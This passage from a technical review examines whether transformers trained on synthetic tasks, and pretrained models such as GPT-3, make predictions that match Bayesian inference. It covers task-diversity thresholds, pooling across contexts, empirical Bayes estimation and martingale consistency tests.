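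They also trained transformers on a single family, functions built from waves of different frequencies, to test whether transformers have a built-in preference for smooth functions. The transformer favoured no frequency when all were equally common in training, but favoured low frequencies when those dominated the training data, so its preference came from the training prior.

Panwar and colleagues could not compute the exact posterior mean for mixtures that included decision trees or small neural networks. They could only show that a transformer trained on the mixture did as well on each family as one trained on that family alone, which is weaker evidence of Bayesian inference. In *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024), transformers approximated the exact Bayesian prediction less well as the number of dimensions or mixture components increased.

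### When the list of tasks is finite

All of these regression experiments drew new coefficients for every training sequence. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, instead drew *M* coefficient vectors from a standard normal distribution before training and reused them throughout, with new inputs and noise each time. Each task had 8 dimensions and a noise variance σ² of 0.25, and a prompt held up to 16 examples.

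Two Bayesian predictors are candidates here. The posterior mean under the actual training distribution averages the coefficient vectors on the list, weighted by how well each fits the prompt:

$$\hat w_{\text{list}}=\sum_{i=1}^{M}\pi_i\,w^{(i)},\qquad \pi_i\propto\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j\big(y_j-w^{(i)\top}x_j\big)^2\Big)$$

The posterior mean under the normal distribution that produced the list is again ridge regression, here with a penalty of σ² because the coefficients have variance 1:

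$$\hat w_{\text{ridge}}=(X^\top X+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^\top y$$

Wurgaft and colleagues later named these the memorizing and the generalizing predictor. For example, suppose each task has a single coefficient, the list holds the slopes −1, 0.5 and 2, and the prompt comes from a new task with a slope of 1. After one example with input 1 and outcome 1, the memorizing predictor estimates a slope of 0.77 and the generalizing predictor, ridge regression, estimates 0.80. After five such examples, ridge regression estimates 0.95, while the memorizing predictor estimates 0.50, the nearest slope in the list.

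With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformers behaved like the memorizing predictor, accurate on the training tasks and poor on new ones. With more tasks, they became much better than the memorizing predictor on new tasks. The effect of further training changed at a *task-diversity threshold* between 2<sup>14</sup> and 2<sup>15</sup> tasks (16,384 and 32,768). Training on more sequences per task moved the predictions towards the memorizing predictor below this threshold and towards ridge regression above it, even though the list of training tasks stayed the same.

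Raventós and colleagues called this behaviour non-Bayesian because the memorizing predictor is Bayes-optimal for the network's training distribution. Above the threshold, the network did not reach the minimum of its training loss, and more training moved it closer to a predictor with a higher loss. The standard run contained 128 million sequences, or about 3,900 for each of 32,768 tasks, so the network had many opportunities to memorize the tasks.

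To test whether the network might have stored the list imprecisely, Raventós and colleagues built a predictor that replaced each listed task with a narrow normal distribution centered on it, choosing the width that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still did better than this predictor. They also trained a smaller transformer for four times as long, and its threshold stayed between 2<sup>11</sup> and 2<sup>12</sup> tasks. The larger models' threshold was roughly 2<sup>14</sup>, 2<sup>15</sup> and 2<sup>16</sup> tasks at 8, 16 and 32 dimensions, a modest increase given that the number of tasks needed to cover the space grows exponentially with dimension.

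Whether the result counts as Bayesian depends on which prior the hypothesis states. A transformer above the threshold passes the test if that prior is the normal distribution, but fails if it is the list, because it is too accurate on new tasks. The transformer that would answer 0.44 for a fair coin after training on biases of 0.2 and 0.8 would fail for the same reason. Knowing the training set therefore does not settle which prior to use, and it is worth computing the reference for each.

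### Trading loss against complexity

At intermediate numbers of tasks, a transformer first approaches the generalizing predictor during training and later moves to the memorizing one, a pattern known as *transient generalization*. Panwar and colleagues saw a version of this in transformers that generalized to a large set of tasks early in training but later lost the ability. Aswadi and colleagues found both this pattern and the task-diversity threshold again when they recovered the models' priors instead of comparing predictions.

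The log-loss identity does not explain why a network would pass through a worse predictor on the way to a better one. Wurgaft and colleagues explain it as a trade-off. They treat training as if it were a Bayesian choice between the two predictors, with a prior that favours simple ones. After *N* training steps on *M* tasks, the log odds in favour of the memorizing predictor are

$$\eta(N,M)=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(M)-\Delta K(M)$$

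Here Δ*L* is the memorizing predictor's advantage in average loss on the training tasks. Δ*K* is how much more complex that predictor is. It is more complex because a program that contains a long list is longer than one that contains only a formula. Complexity in this sense is uncomputable, so Wurgaft and colleagues estimated it by compressing each predictor's code and data, and raised the result to a fitted power β. The exponent 1 − α reflects how neural networks typically improve more slowly as training continues. The memorizing predictor has a weight of 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−η</sup>) in the weighted average that describes the transformer's output.

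Early in training, *N* is small and complexity decides, so the generalizing predictor dominates. The loss term grows with every step and eventually wins. A longer list delays the switch in two ways, because it is more complex to store and because it leaves less to gain: with many tasks on the list, the two predictors give similar answers. Setting η to zero gives the time of the switch:

$$N^*(M)=\left[\frac{\Delta K(M)}{\gamma\,\Delta L(M)}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

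If α were 0.5, doubling the ratio in brackets would quadruple the time.

Researchers fitted a formula's three parameters, α, β and γ, to transformers' predictions in three kinds of task: drawing balls from urns, linear regression and classification. The formula then reproduced predictions at task counts and training times not used in the fitting. Across experiments with different network widths, prompt lengths and dimensions, it explained 97% of the variance in regression on average and matched the transformers' answers in classification 92% of the time. The time to the switch also grew faster than the number of tasks, as the formula implies, although the last two measured points deviated from the predicted curve.

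This is strong evidence that the outputs move between two known predictors in an orderly way, but weaker evidence for the explanation, because the fitted power gives the complexity term some flexibility and compressed code length is only a proxy for how hard a predictor is for a transformer to implement. Wurgaft and colleagues call the use of this proxy a crucial limitation.

They reply that whether the behaviour is Bayesian depends on the assumptions. The generalizing predictor is Bayes-optimal for the distribution the list was drawn from, and learning it can be optimal for a learner that favours simple solutions. This is a reasonable defence of the word "Bayesian", but it concerns the training process. Even if it is correct, it leaves open whether the network combines evidence correctly within a prompt.

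### The simplest hypothesis that fits

Simplicity also matters within a single prompt, for a reason unrelated to training bias. In *In-Context Occam's Razor*, Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on equal numbers of two kinds of Markov chain, one in which the next symbol depended on the last symbol and one in which it depended on the last three. They drew new transition probabilities for every sequence. The richer kind can reproduce the simpler one exactly, so a network could use three-symbol statistics for every prompt.

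The transformers' predictions matched the frequencies of what had followed the last symbol when the sequence came from an unseen one-symbol chain, and of what had followed the last three symbols when it came from a three-symbol chain. In regression tests with 10 or 20 inputs, half of the tasks used only the first half of the inputs. When a prompt from one of these tasks had too few examples to rule out that the other inputs mattered, the predictions were closest to the solution that ignored them.

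The explanation lies in the marginal likelihood, the average probability that a family of hypotheses gives to the data. For a chain of order *s* over *V* symbols and a long prompt of length *T*,

$$\log p(\text{prompt}\mid s)\approx \log p(\text{prompt}\mid\text{best fit of order }s)-\frac{V^s(V-1)}{2}\log T$$

A chain over *V* symbols that conditions on the previous *s* symbols has *V<sup>s</sup>*(*V* − 1) free probabilities. With three symbols, that is 6 when the chain conditions on one previous symbol and 54 when it conditions on three. If the additional probabilities improve the fit, the improvement grows in proportion to *T* and soon exceeds the penalty, which grows only with log *T*. Otherwise, the penalty favors the shorter context.

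The odds between two hypotheses about coin flips can be calculated exactly. Suppose one hypothesis is that heads always has the same unknown probability, and the other is that it has one unknown probability after heads and another after tails, with flat priors on all three probabilities. A prompt contains 20 flips that follow heads and 20 that follow tails. If 10 flips in each group are heads, the odds are 2.7 to 1 in favour of the simpler hypothesis. If 15 of the flips after heads and 5 of those after tails are heads, the odds are 53 to 1 against it. The first result favours the simpler hypothesis without any added preference for simplicity, because the richer hypothesis spreads its probability over more possible data sets and therefore gives less to each.

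A control experiment supports this reading. Deora and colleagues trained other transformers only on the richer chains and then showed them sequences from the simpler kind. They did not switch to one-symbol statistics, so the preference depended on the training mixture, like the preference for low frequencies in Panwar and colleagues' experiments.

Deora and colleagues compared predictions with observed frequencies, which approximate the posterior predictive only in long prompts. *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (2026) uses exact posteriors for comparison. A transformer with 2.8 million parameters closely matched the entropy, a measure of how spread out a prediction is, of a Bayesian predictor that has to infer the family, even for families that do not contain one another. Matching entropy is a weaker test than a small KL divergence, because different distributions can have the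 same entropy.

### Predictions that separate the accounts

The log-loss identity, the threshold and the trade-off imply different outcomes if training continues for a very long time on a long but finite list of tasks. The identity implies that a network with enough capacity and successful optimization must end at the memorizing predictor, however long the list. Raventós and colleagues expect a network trained on more tasks than the threshold to keep approaching ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues' account implies that the network should eventually move away from ridge regression and toward the memorizing predictor, slowly and along an S-shaped curve.

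The evidence is mixed on whether models trained on many tasks eventually switch to the memorizing predictor. In the longest regression runs by Raventós and colleagues, the models' predictions kept getting closer to ridge regression above the threshold. In the urn task, Wurgaft and colleagues saw a slow drift towards the memorizing predictor even with many tasks. But their formula also allows the switch time to approach infinity once the two predictors are similar enough, and a finite run cannot show whether a model that hasn't switched would do so with more training.

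*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) suggests that a transformer may not switch between memorizing and generalizing on all its training tasks at once. The paper's experiments with Markov chains scored each chain separately by subtracting the generalizing predictor's loss from the transformer's. With more than about 256 chains, the model memorized only some of them, and a linear extrapolation suggests that it would memorize none beyond about 5,000. An average of two complete predictors does not predict this partial memorization, because it implies that memorization advances on all the tasks together. A fixed threshold between two modes does not predict it either, although the possible limit near 5,000, which is extrapolated, resembles one.

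Network size matters less. Wurgaft and colleagues predict that wider networks penalize complexity less and so memorize longer lists, and their urn experiments support this. Raventós and colleagues found that the threshold rose with the width of their small transformer, but widening their larger one did not change it.

In-context Occam's razor predicts that the weight on each family changes as the prompt provides more evidence, and that the model has no preference for a simple family that was absent from training. In the trade-off formula, the weights of the two predictors depend on the amount of training and the number of tasks, and they stay fixed as the prompt grows.

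Coin flips can test this last difference. Suppose a network gives equal weight to a list of two biases, 0.2 and 0.8, and to a flat prior over all biases, and then sees 14 heads in 32 flips. The probability that the next flip is heads is 0.20 under the list and 0.44 under the flat prior. If the weights stay fixed, the network predicts 0.32. A Bayesian predictor that began with equal weights would predict 0.44, because the flips are 43 times more likely under the flat prior. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted their formula to sequences from the training tasks, where such prompts are rare, and they leave its extension to new tasks for later work.

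## Pooling evidence across related contexts in one prompt

Each prompt in the known-prior experiments described so far held one unknown task, so there was no evidence to pool across tasks. Feder and Urbanke also trained transformers on prompts that resemble several labelled coins from one new bag, where the model has to infer the hyperparameters as it processes the prompt.

### One unknown distribution behind 64 contexts

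The shared-base source is a Markov chain over 64 symbols. Each symbol is a context, and its row of probabilities is a variation on one *base law*, *q*. The base law follows Zipf's law with an exponent α between 0.5 and 1.5, and a random ordering determines which symbols are common. Each context *a* also gets a random vector *V<sub>a</sub>*, which reshapes the base law:

$$p(b\mid a)\;\propto\;q_b\,V_a(b)$$

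Rescaling then makes each row sum to one. For example, with three symbols and a base law of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), a context with the vector (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) has the row (0.36, 0.21, 0.43), and a context with the vector (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) has the row (0.75, 0.15, 0.10).

An integer *L* from 0 to 8 controls how much the rows differ. Each *V<sub>a</sub>* is the entrywise product of *L* vectors drawn at random from all distributions over the symbols. If *L* is 0, every row equals the base law, and complete pooling is correct. As *L* grows, each row concentrates on a few symbols of its own, and other contexts become less informative. The base law therefore corresponds to the group mean, and *L* to the spread. Every sequence gets a new α, ordering, *L* and set of rows, so a model can learn from training only how such sequences arise.

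The uniform-base source is a control. Its rows still share *L*, but the base law is always uniform, so what followed one symbol gives no hint about which symbols will follow another.

### Computing the reference and the gap

Let *M<sub>a</sub>* be the counts of what followed symbol *a*, and let *Z<sub>L</sub>*(*M<sub>a</sub>*; *q*) be the probability of those observations averaged over *V<sub>a</sub>*. The probability of a whole sequence is

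$$Q(x_1,\ldots,x_n)=\mathbb{E}_{\alpha,\,L,\,\text{ordering}}\left[q(x_1)\prod_{a=1}^{64}Z_L(M_a;q)\right]$$

The average over the hyperparameters comes after the product, as in the general formula for a hierarchical model. The predicted probability of the next symbol is the probability of the sequence with that symbol added, divided by the probability of the sequence without it.

Each *Z<sub>L</sub>* requires only a one-dimensional integral. Summing over orderings is harder, because 64 symbols have about 10<sup>89</sup> of them. Feder and Urbanke computed this sum exactly for prompts of one and four tokens. For longer prompts they used Markov chain Monte Carlo, ran it twice on every sequence with different settings, and kept the numerical error in the average loss below 0.0024 bits.

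The transformer and the reference received the same sequences, and each prediction was scored against the true row, not just the next symbol, which removes some noise. The shared-base tests fixed α at 1 and used a few chosen values of *L*, while the reference averaged over the full prior, so the gap to Bayes can be slightly negative.

### Visible and hidden structure

In two further sources, each token stands for a pair of coordinates, and each coordinate follows its own Markov chain. Two tokens with the same first coordinate therefore have the same probabilities for the next first coordinate, so what follows one token is evidence about what follows the other. With a known encoding, the table that assigns 8 × 8 pairs to tokens never changes, so the model can learn it during training. With a hidden encoding, every sequence has a new table for 2 × 8 pairs, and the model has to work out from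 the prompt which tokens share a coordinate.

The gaps below, in bits per prediction, cover all the tested settings and training runs:

| Source | Layers | Largest gap at any prompt length | Gap after 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known encoding | 2 | 0.124 | 0.004 to 0.009 |
| Known encoding | 4 | 0.049 | 0.001 to 0.006 |
| Uniform base | 2 | 0.087 | 0.024 to 0.068 |
| Uniform base | 4 | 0.041 | up to 0.028 |
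| Hidden encoding | 2 | 0.13 | 0.096 to 0.105 |
| Hidden encoding | 8 | 0.025 | about 0.002 |

Two-layer models come close to the reference when the structure is visible in the tokens, although the gap can exceed 0.1 bits partway through a prompt. Two layers are not enough for the hidden encoding. After 1,024 tokens, the two-layer models lost 0.143 and 0.134 bits relative to a predictor that knew the true probabilities, while the reference lost 0.038 and eight-layer models lost 0.040. A Bayesian predictor that treated the 16 tokens as unrelated contexts lost 0.124 bits, so the two-layer models were no better at that point than a method without pooling.

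The eight-layer models were also four times as wide and trained on four times as many sequences. Longer training alone does not explain the improvement, because the two-layer models still lost 0.128 and 0.120 bits after it. Chance also matters, since two four-layer models that differed only in their random seed and training sequences lost 0.107 and 0.056 bits. Feder and Urbanke suggest that a network needs early layers to count what follows each token and later ones to compare tokens with one another, but they did not inspect the networks to check.

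The shared-base source gives the most direct evidence about hyperparameters. After 64 tokens, the gaps in the two training runs were:

| *L* | 2 layers | 4 layers | 8 layers, more training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (identical rows) | 0.217, 0.220 | 0.040, 0.029 | 0.007, 0.003 |
| 1 | 0.115, 0.121 | 0.017, 0.010 | 0.007, 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.012, 0.023 | 0.015, 0.014 | 0.003, 0.004 |
| 8 (very different rows) | 0.089, 0.082 | 0.005, 0.010 | −0.002, 0.003 |

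The two-layer models do well at middle values of *L* and badly at both extremes. A network that always pooled by the same moderate amount would produce this pattern, though other weaknesses could also produce it. The eight-layer models stay close to the reference at every *L*, which a fixed amount of pooling would be unlikely to achieve, so they seem to infer from the prompt how much contexts differ and pool accordingly. None of the comparisons includes a predictor with the right base law but a fixed *L*, which would have shown how many bits this adjustment saves.

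### A context that appears for the first time

When a symbol appears for the first time, the model has not yet seen what follows it, so only other contexts can help predict the next symbol. For these predictions in the shared-base source with *L* = 1, after 64 tokens, the reference's loss is 0.799 bits lower than that of a uniform prediction, and an eight-layer transformer's loss is 0.793 bits lower. In the uniform-base source, the correct prediction is uniform, and a transformer trained on that source loses only about 0.0005 bits by deviating from it.

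The main rival is a predictor that ignores contexts and uses the overall frequency of each symbol in the prompt, after adding half a count to every symbol. Its loss and that of the eight-layer transformers, relative to the reference after 64 tokens, were:

| *L* | Sequences | Transformers | Symbol frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 0.014, 0.012 | 0.055 |
| 1 | 59 | 0.006, 0.000 | 0.050 |
| 4 | 66 | 0.014, 0.011 | 0.032 |
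| 8 | 57 | 0.012, 0.007 | 0.211 |

After 4 or 16 tokens, symbol frequencies often predict as well as the transformers, so short prompts would not have distinguished the two. The difference is clearest at *L* = 8, probably because one or two contexts that strongly favour a symbol can be enough to make it frequent overall, as in MacKay and Peto's "you see" example. At *L* = 4 the difference is within the sampling error.

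This is good evidence of pooling within a prompt, and the control shows that the transformers pool only if their training data made pooling useful. But the test covers only contexts with no data of their own, so it does not measure how a transformer weighs a context's few observations against data from other contexts. Feder and Urbanke also report that D'Angelo and colleagues (2026) saw transformers use evidence from related contexts on data from a hierarchical Dirichlet model, although that study compared them with counting rules rather than a full posterior.

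In the control, each transformer was trained on only one source. In another experiment, one model was trained on three sources (known encoding, uniform base and shared base) and had to infer which one had produced its prompt. With four layers, its gap after four tokens was 0.005 bits in one run and 0.003 in the other. No prompt length guarantees that this inference succeeds. An endless sequence would reveal all 64 rows exactly, but when *L* is above 0, either the shared-base or the uniform-base source could have produced those rows. More text gives more data on each context, but there are only 64 contexts, which limits what anyone can learn about the distribution behind them.

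### When a context's own record becomes useful

When a symbol has appeared before, a model can also use what followed it. To measure how much this helps, Feder and Urbanke trained pairs of four-layer transformers. In each pair, one model was trained on normal sequences and the other on the same sequences with all tokens after the first shuffled, so it could learn how often symbols occur but not what tends to follow each one. They tested both models on normal sequences, and likewise compared the reference with a Bayesian predictor that uses only symbol frequencies.

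At *L* = 3, the reference gained 0.262 bits from the information in the order after 64 tokens, and the transformer gained 0.263. After 16 tokens, the reference gained 0.079 bits and the transformers 0.084 or 0.085. When *L* is 0, the order contains no information, and allowing for the possibility that it does makes predictions slightly worse. After 32 tokens, this loss was 0.031 bits for the reference but 0.067 and 0.061 for the transformers. These four-layer models apparently relied too much on each context's own record when the contexts were identical.

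### Prompts from outside the training family

Two further tests used sequences that the training data could not have produced. In the first, the researchers took the source with a known encoding and randomly relabelled its 64 tokens. A model that keeps the trained encoding then groups the wrong contexts together. As the prompt grows, its extra loss approaches

$$R_\infty=H_1+H_2-H_{12}$$

Here the coordinates are those that the old encoding assigns. *H*<sub>1</sub> is the average uncertainty, in bits, about the next token's first coordinate given only the current token's first coordinate, and *H*<sub>2</sub> is the same for the second coordinate. *H*<sub>12</sub> is the uncertainty about the whole next token given the whole current token. The difference is the information that two separate chains cannot express, and more text does not remove this loss. For sources with *L* = 4 in both coordinates,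 the formula gives 2.237 bits. After 1,024 tokens, the reference had a loss of 2.299 bits and the two-layer transformer 2.309. The gap was larger after 32 tokens, when the two-layer transformer's loss was 0.209 bits higher than the reference's and that of four-layer models was 0.062 bits higher.

In the second test, one or both coordinates switched to new transition probabilities after 256 tokens. Because the reference treats the coordinates separately, two changes should add exactly twice as much loss as one. After 1,024 tokens, the transformer's extra loss from two changes was 0.350 bits, close to the 0.345 bits obtained by doubling its extra loss from one. Any predictor that treats the two coordinates separately and alike would also show this doubling. Total loss after both changes is a more demanding comparison, and it was 0.416 bits for the transformer and 0.417 for the reference. Both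 were still far above the 0.06 to 0.07 bits of an unchanged source, because neither discarded the outdated evidence.

In a simpler control with coins, the transformer matched the Bayesian reference less closely. Feder and Urbanke trained a transformer on coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.8 and tested it on a coin with a bias of 0.4. After 256 flips, the reference's loss was 0.151 bits per flip and the transformer's was 0.130. When the bias switched from 0.2 to 0.8 after 128 flips, the transformer's loss at one point fell 0.174 bits below the reference's, so it shifted away from the first bias sooner than Bayes' rule allows. Such prompts are very rare in training, so the log-loss identity hardly constrains the transformer's predictions on them.

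All the evidence comes from artificial sources with at most 64 symbols and transformers with at most 26 million parameters. Some of the smaller models had only one training run. The hyperparameter α was 1 in every shared-base test, so the results do not show how well the transformers infer it across its range.

### Many contexts with one observation each

The shared-base source has a common distribution of known form with a few unknown settings. *Solving Empirical Bayes via Transformers* (Teh, Jabbour and Polyanskiy, 2025) leaves the whole distribution unknown. Each prompt is a list of counts, such as the goals that each of 512 hockey players scored in a season. Each count *X<sub>i</sub>* follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts, with its own mean θ<sub>i</sub>, and the means come from an unknown distribution π. The task is to estimate every θ<sub>i</sub>. Each player is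 a context with one observation, and all the players form the group.

If π were known, the best estimate for a player with *x* goals would be the posterior mean, which for Poisson counts simplifies to

$$\mathbb{E}[\theta\mid X=x]=(x+1)\,\frac{f(x+1)}{f(x)}$$

where *f*(*x*) is the overall probability of the count *x*. Herbert Robbins proposed in the 1950s to replace *f* with the observed frequencies. Suppose 40 players scored 3 goals and 30 scored 4. The estimate for a player with 3 goals is then 4 × 30/40, or 3. If only 10 players scored 4, it falls to 1, although the player's own record is the same. The example shows how strongly other contexts can matter, and also how erratic the rule is when the frequencies are small. Nonparametric maximum likelihood (NPMLE), a plug-in method, is more stable. It uses whichever distribution π makes the observed counts most probable and assumes nothing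 about its shape.

Teh and colleagues trained transformers with 18 and 24 layers, but only about 25,600 parameters, on lists of 512 simulated counts with means up to 50. Each list had a new π, drawn from one of two broad families. The transformers received no position information because the order of the players is irrelevant. They were trained on squared error, so they estimate only posterior means.

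The measure of success is *regret*, here the extra squared error compared with an estimator that knows π. At the training length, the transformers had lower regret than NPMLE on a family of priors seen in training and on two kinds of prior not seen in training. On one of the unseen kinds, their regret was at most half that of NPMLE, even with lists up to four times the training length. On the other, the prior that makes estimation hardest, NPMLE had lower regret at the longest length. The transformers were also about 100 times faster.

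The researchers then used the same transformers, without retraining, on real data. The hockey task was to predict each player's goals in the next season, and the baseball task was to predict hits in the rest of a season from its first part. For books, the transformers read the word counts in about the first 2,000 tokens and predicted how often each word would occur in the remainder. The table gives the average reduction in root-mean-square error, compared with using each raw count as the estimate:

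| Data | Robbins | NPMLE | 18 layers | 24 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hockey, all players | −30.6% | 3.2% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Hockey, defenders | −19.5% | 6.5% | 7.3% | 7.4% |
| Baseball, batting | −32.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% | 4.6% |
| Baseball, pitching | −21.7% | 4.7% | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Books | −4.6% | 10.8% | 10.4% | 11.4% |

The transformers' advantage over NPMLE is under one percentage point everywhere. It is statistically significant for baseball and for hockey defenders but not for all hockey players together, and on books the 18-layer model did worse than NPMLE. The practical gain is mainly speed. The more important result for the hierarchical hypothesis is that networks this small can learn from a single list how to adjust every estimate in it, including lists of real data. But π is unknown for real data, so these tests cannot measure how far the networks are from the Bayes estimator.

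Teh and colleagues also looked for the classical methods inside the transformers. They trained small decoders to read from each layer how often a count occurs in the list, which Robbins' rule uses, and the probability that NPMLE assigns to that count. Both quantities became harder to recover in deeper layers, whereas the count itself was easy to recover from every layer. They concluded that the transformers work differently from either method. That is plausible, but a simple decoder can miss information stored in a more complicated form, and the early layers may use the frequencies before the later ones discard them.

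### Why one training distribution can be enough

No finite training run includes every possible π, so it is not obvious why the transformers work on new ones. *Universal priors* bases an explanation on the ideal Bayesian estimator for the training distribution. In its main example, each training list has its own π, made up of a few values drawn at random from the allowed range and given random weights. Two lists can therefore have quite different distributions, and the estimator has to infer the distribution for each list.

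The estimator's calculation is easy to state. To estimate θ<sub>i</sub>, it uses all the *other* counts to infer π, averages over the distributions that remain plausible, and combines the result with *X<sub>i</sub>*. As the list grows, the inferred distribution approaches the true one, provided the training distribution puts enough probability near every candidate. With *n* counts, the regret under any π on the allowed range is at most of the order of

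$$\frac{(\log n)^3}{n\,(\log\log n)^2}$$

which is only a factor of log *n* above the best that any method can guarantee. The paper also proves that an NPMLE estimator restricted to the same range can be improved upon: if the upper limit is a whole number of at least 3, another estimator has no more regret under any π and less under some.

These results assume a network that has learned the ideal estimator. The theory guarantees this only with an amount of training data that grows faster than any power of *n*, so support for the assumption has to come from experiments. The researchers trained transformers on mixtures of 2, 5 or 10 fixed distributions, for which the exact estimator is easy to compute. The differences between the transformers' estimates and the exact ones were small compared with the exact estimator's regret.

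The theory also predicts a specific error on prompts longer than those in training. Without information about position, the output for a count depends only on that count and on the proportions of the different counts in the list. Repeating the entire list therefore leaves every estimate unchanged, although a Bayesian who took the repeated counts as new observations would become more certain about π. A network trained on *n* counts treats a list of *n*<sub>test</sub> counts as if it contained only *n* observations' worth of evidence about π:

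$$p(\pi\mid X)\;\propto\;p(\pi)\left[\prod_{i=1}^{n_{\text{test}}}f_\pi(X_i)\right]^{n/n_{\text{test}}}$$

In experiments with several training and test lengths, the transformers' estimates were closest to this formula when the exponent was about *n*/*n*<sub>test</sub>. Regret can still fall on longer lists because the proportions become more accurate, but it eventually levels off.

In the earlier example of normally distributed contexts, the variance of the group mean was 3 divided by the number of contexts. A network of this type that was trained on 10 contexts and then given 30 would act as if the variance were still 0.3 instead of 0.1. A tester could mistake this error for a general failure to pool. Ordinary language models receive information about position, so they need not make this particular error, but a match at the training length doesn't guarantee a match on longer prompts for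 them either.

### Several tasks in one prompt for GPT-3

The transformers above were trained on groups of contexts, which favored learning to pool. *Meta-in-context learning in large language models* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2023) tested a pretrained model, OpenAI's GPT-3 (text-davinci-002), on related tasks. Each prompt described up to five "machines" that turn an input *x* into an output *y*, and showed five examples for each. Every machine was a linear function with a little noise. The slopes came from a normal distribution with mean −2 and standard deviation 1, and the intercepts from one with mean −100 and standard deviation 1. The means were negative because GPT-3 tended to expect positive, increasing functions.

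GPT-3's squared error fell with each additional example from a machine and with each additional machine. To estimate the model's prior for a new machine, the researchers had it predict outputs for 20 inputs in a row before giving it any examples from that machine, adding each prediction to the prompt. At first it predicted increasing functions. After two machines it predicted decreasing ones, and after three the intercepts of its predicted functions had moved from around zero to around −100.

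The text of a prompt can change what a pretrained model predicts for a new, related context, as inference about the group mean in a hierarchical model requires. It is less clear how closely this change follows Bayes' rule, because Coda-Forno and colleagues compared GPT-3 only with two regressions, one that started from a standard normal prior and one that was given the true distribution. Neither regression estimated the group's distribution from the earlier machines.

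Most of the improvement could also come from simply copying the last machine's slope and intercept, which requires no estimate of the group's mean or spread. Suppose a model has seen four machines and must guess the slope and intercept of a fifth. For the slope, guessing zero gives a typical error of 2.2, copying the last machine gives 1.4, and averaging all four gives 1.1. For the intercept, the errors are 100, 1.4 and 1.1. The experiment also did not vary the spread between machines, so it cannot show whether GPT-3 would rely less on earlier machines if they had differed more.

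In a second experiment, GPT-3 visited up to five casinos and made ten choices between two slot machines in each. The machines' average payouts had a mean of 0 points and a standard deviation of 8. Before the first casino, GPT-3's stated expectations for a machine averaged 545 points, with a standard deviation of 6,359. By the end, they averaged 6.5, with a standard deviation of 4.4. Coda-Forno and colleagues call this a close match to the true distribution. The scale is right, but the mean is too high and the spread too small. This may be partly because GPT-3 increasingly chose the machine that had paid more, and the better of two such machines pays 4.5 points on average.

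GPT-3's choices also improved, and after four casinos it did about as well as a strategy of always picking the machine with the higher estimated payout. But this improvement is weak evidence about hyperparameters, because GPT-3's strategy changed along with its expectations. It exploited the better machine more consistently, which would raise its score even if its expectations about new machines had stayed the same.

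The last experiment used 42 real regression data sets, with five unrelated tasks per prompt and all values rescaled to between −1 and 1. Earlier tasks again reduced the error, mostly for the first prediction in a new task, and GPT-3 gave fewer answers at or beyond the limits of the range. Much of what it learned from the other tasks was therefore probably the range of possible values. The benefit was larger when the new data resembled the earlier data, as one would expect from either partial pooling or copying similar examples. GPT-4 showed the same pattern with slightly larger errors.

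## Checking a pretrained model's predictions for consistency

A tester who does not know a pretrained model's prior can still check whether its predictions are consistent with one another. One check is to shuffle the observations in the prompt and see whether the predictions change. Another is to let the model generate further observations and see whether its prediction stays the same on average, which is called the martingale property.

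### Why imagined flips should not move a forecast

Suppose a coin has landed heads 5 times in 32 flips, and a Bayesian with a flat prior gives heads a probability of 6/34. Now imagine one more flip. With probability 6/34 it lands heads and the forecast rises to 7/35. With probability 28/34 it lands tails and the forecast falls to 6/35. The average is

$$\frac{6}{34}\cdot\frac{7}{35}+\frac{28}{34}\cdot\frac{6}{35}=\frac{6}{34}$$

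Imagining a hundred flips gives the same result, because imagined flips contain no new information about the coin. In general, for observations *Z* of which the first *n* are known,

$$P(Z_{n+1}=z\mid z_{1:n})=P(Z_{n+k}=z\mid z_{1:n})=\mathbb{E}\big[P(Z_{n+k}=z\mid z_{1:n},Z_{n+1},\ldots,Z_{n+k-1})\big]$$

The first equality follows from exchangeability, since swapping observation *n* + 1 with observation *n* + *k* leaves the joint probability unchanged. The second is the law of total probability, which holds for any model that generates text by sampling from its own predictions. The test therefore checks the first equality, which holds if the model assigns later observations the same distribution as the next one.

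### A weaker condition than exchangeability

A forecaster can have the martingale property and still give different predictions when the same observations arrive in a different order. Suppose its probability of heads moves a fifth of the way towards 1 after each head and a fifth of the way towards 0 after each tail. If the current forecast is *p*, the next forecast averages 0.8*p* + 0.2*p* = *p*, so the property always holds. But starting from 0.5, heads then tails gives 0.48, while tails then heads gives 0.52.

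*A probabilistic view on predictive constructions for Bayesian learning* (2022) gives this rule, called exponential smoothing, as an example of martingale predictions that are not exchangeable. *Martingale Posterior Predictive Coherence* (2026) proves the same point with another forecast for binary data. According to Fortini and Petrone, observations generated under the martingale property still become approximately exchangeable in the long run. With exponential smoothing this happens trivially, because the generated flips eventually become all heads or all tails.

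A language model that gives extra weight to recent text could therefore pass the martingale test and fail a shuffling test.

### Coins, measurements and patient records

Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all released between 2020 and 2023. Each prompt contained one of three kinds of synthetic data: coin flips with a bias of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7; normally distributed measurements with a mean of −1, 0 or 1 and a variance of 1; or patient records in which 70% of patients with a fever and 30% of those without one had a disease. The prompt stated that the observations were independent draws from one distribution. The model then continued the data, usually 200 times per setting.

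They computed three statistics from these continuations:

- The first is the average of the first half of a continuation minus the average of the second half. It should be close to zero. For the measurements, they also compared the averages of the squares.
- The second compares how closely each generated value is related to the next one and to a later one. The two relationships should be equally strong. A model that tended to repeat its latest output would fail here even if its average stayed constant.
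- The third is a measure of uncertainty. Each continuation gives an estimate of the coin's bias, and the statistic is the interquartile range of these estimates, the width of their middle half.

The third statistic relies on a method from *Martingale posterior distributions* (Fong, Holmes and Walker, 2021). If a Bayesian simulates endless further flips, the share of heads settles at a different value in each simulation, and these values follow the posterior, which is Beta(6,28) in the example above. A model's continuations are finite, so Falck and colleagues compared how fast the spread of these values shrinks as the number of observations grows. When the continuation grows in proportion to the data, four times as many observations should halve the spread.

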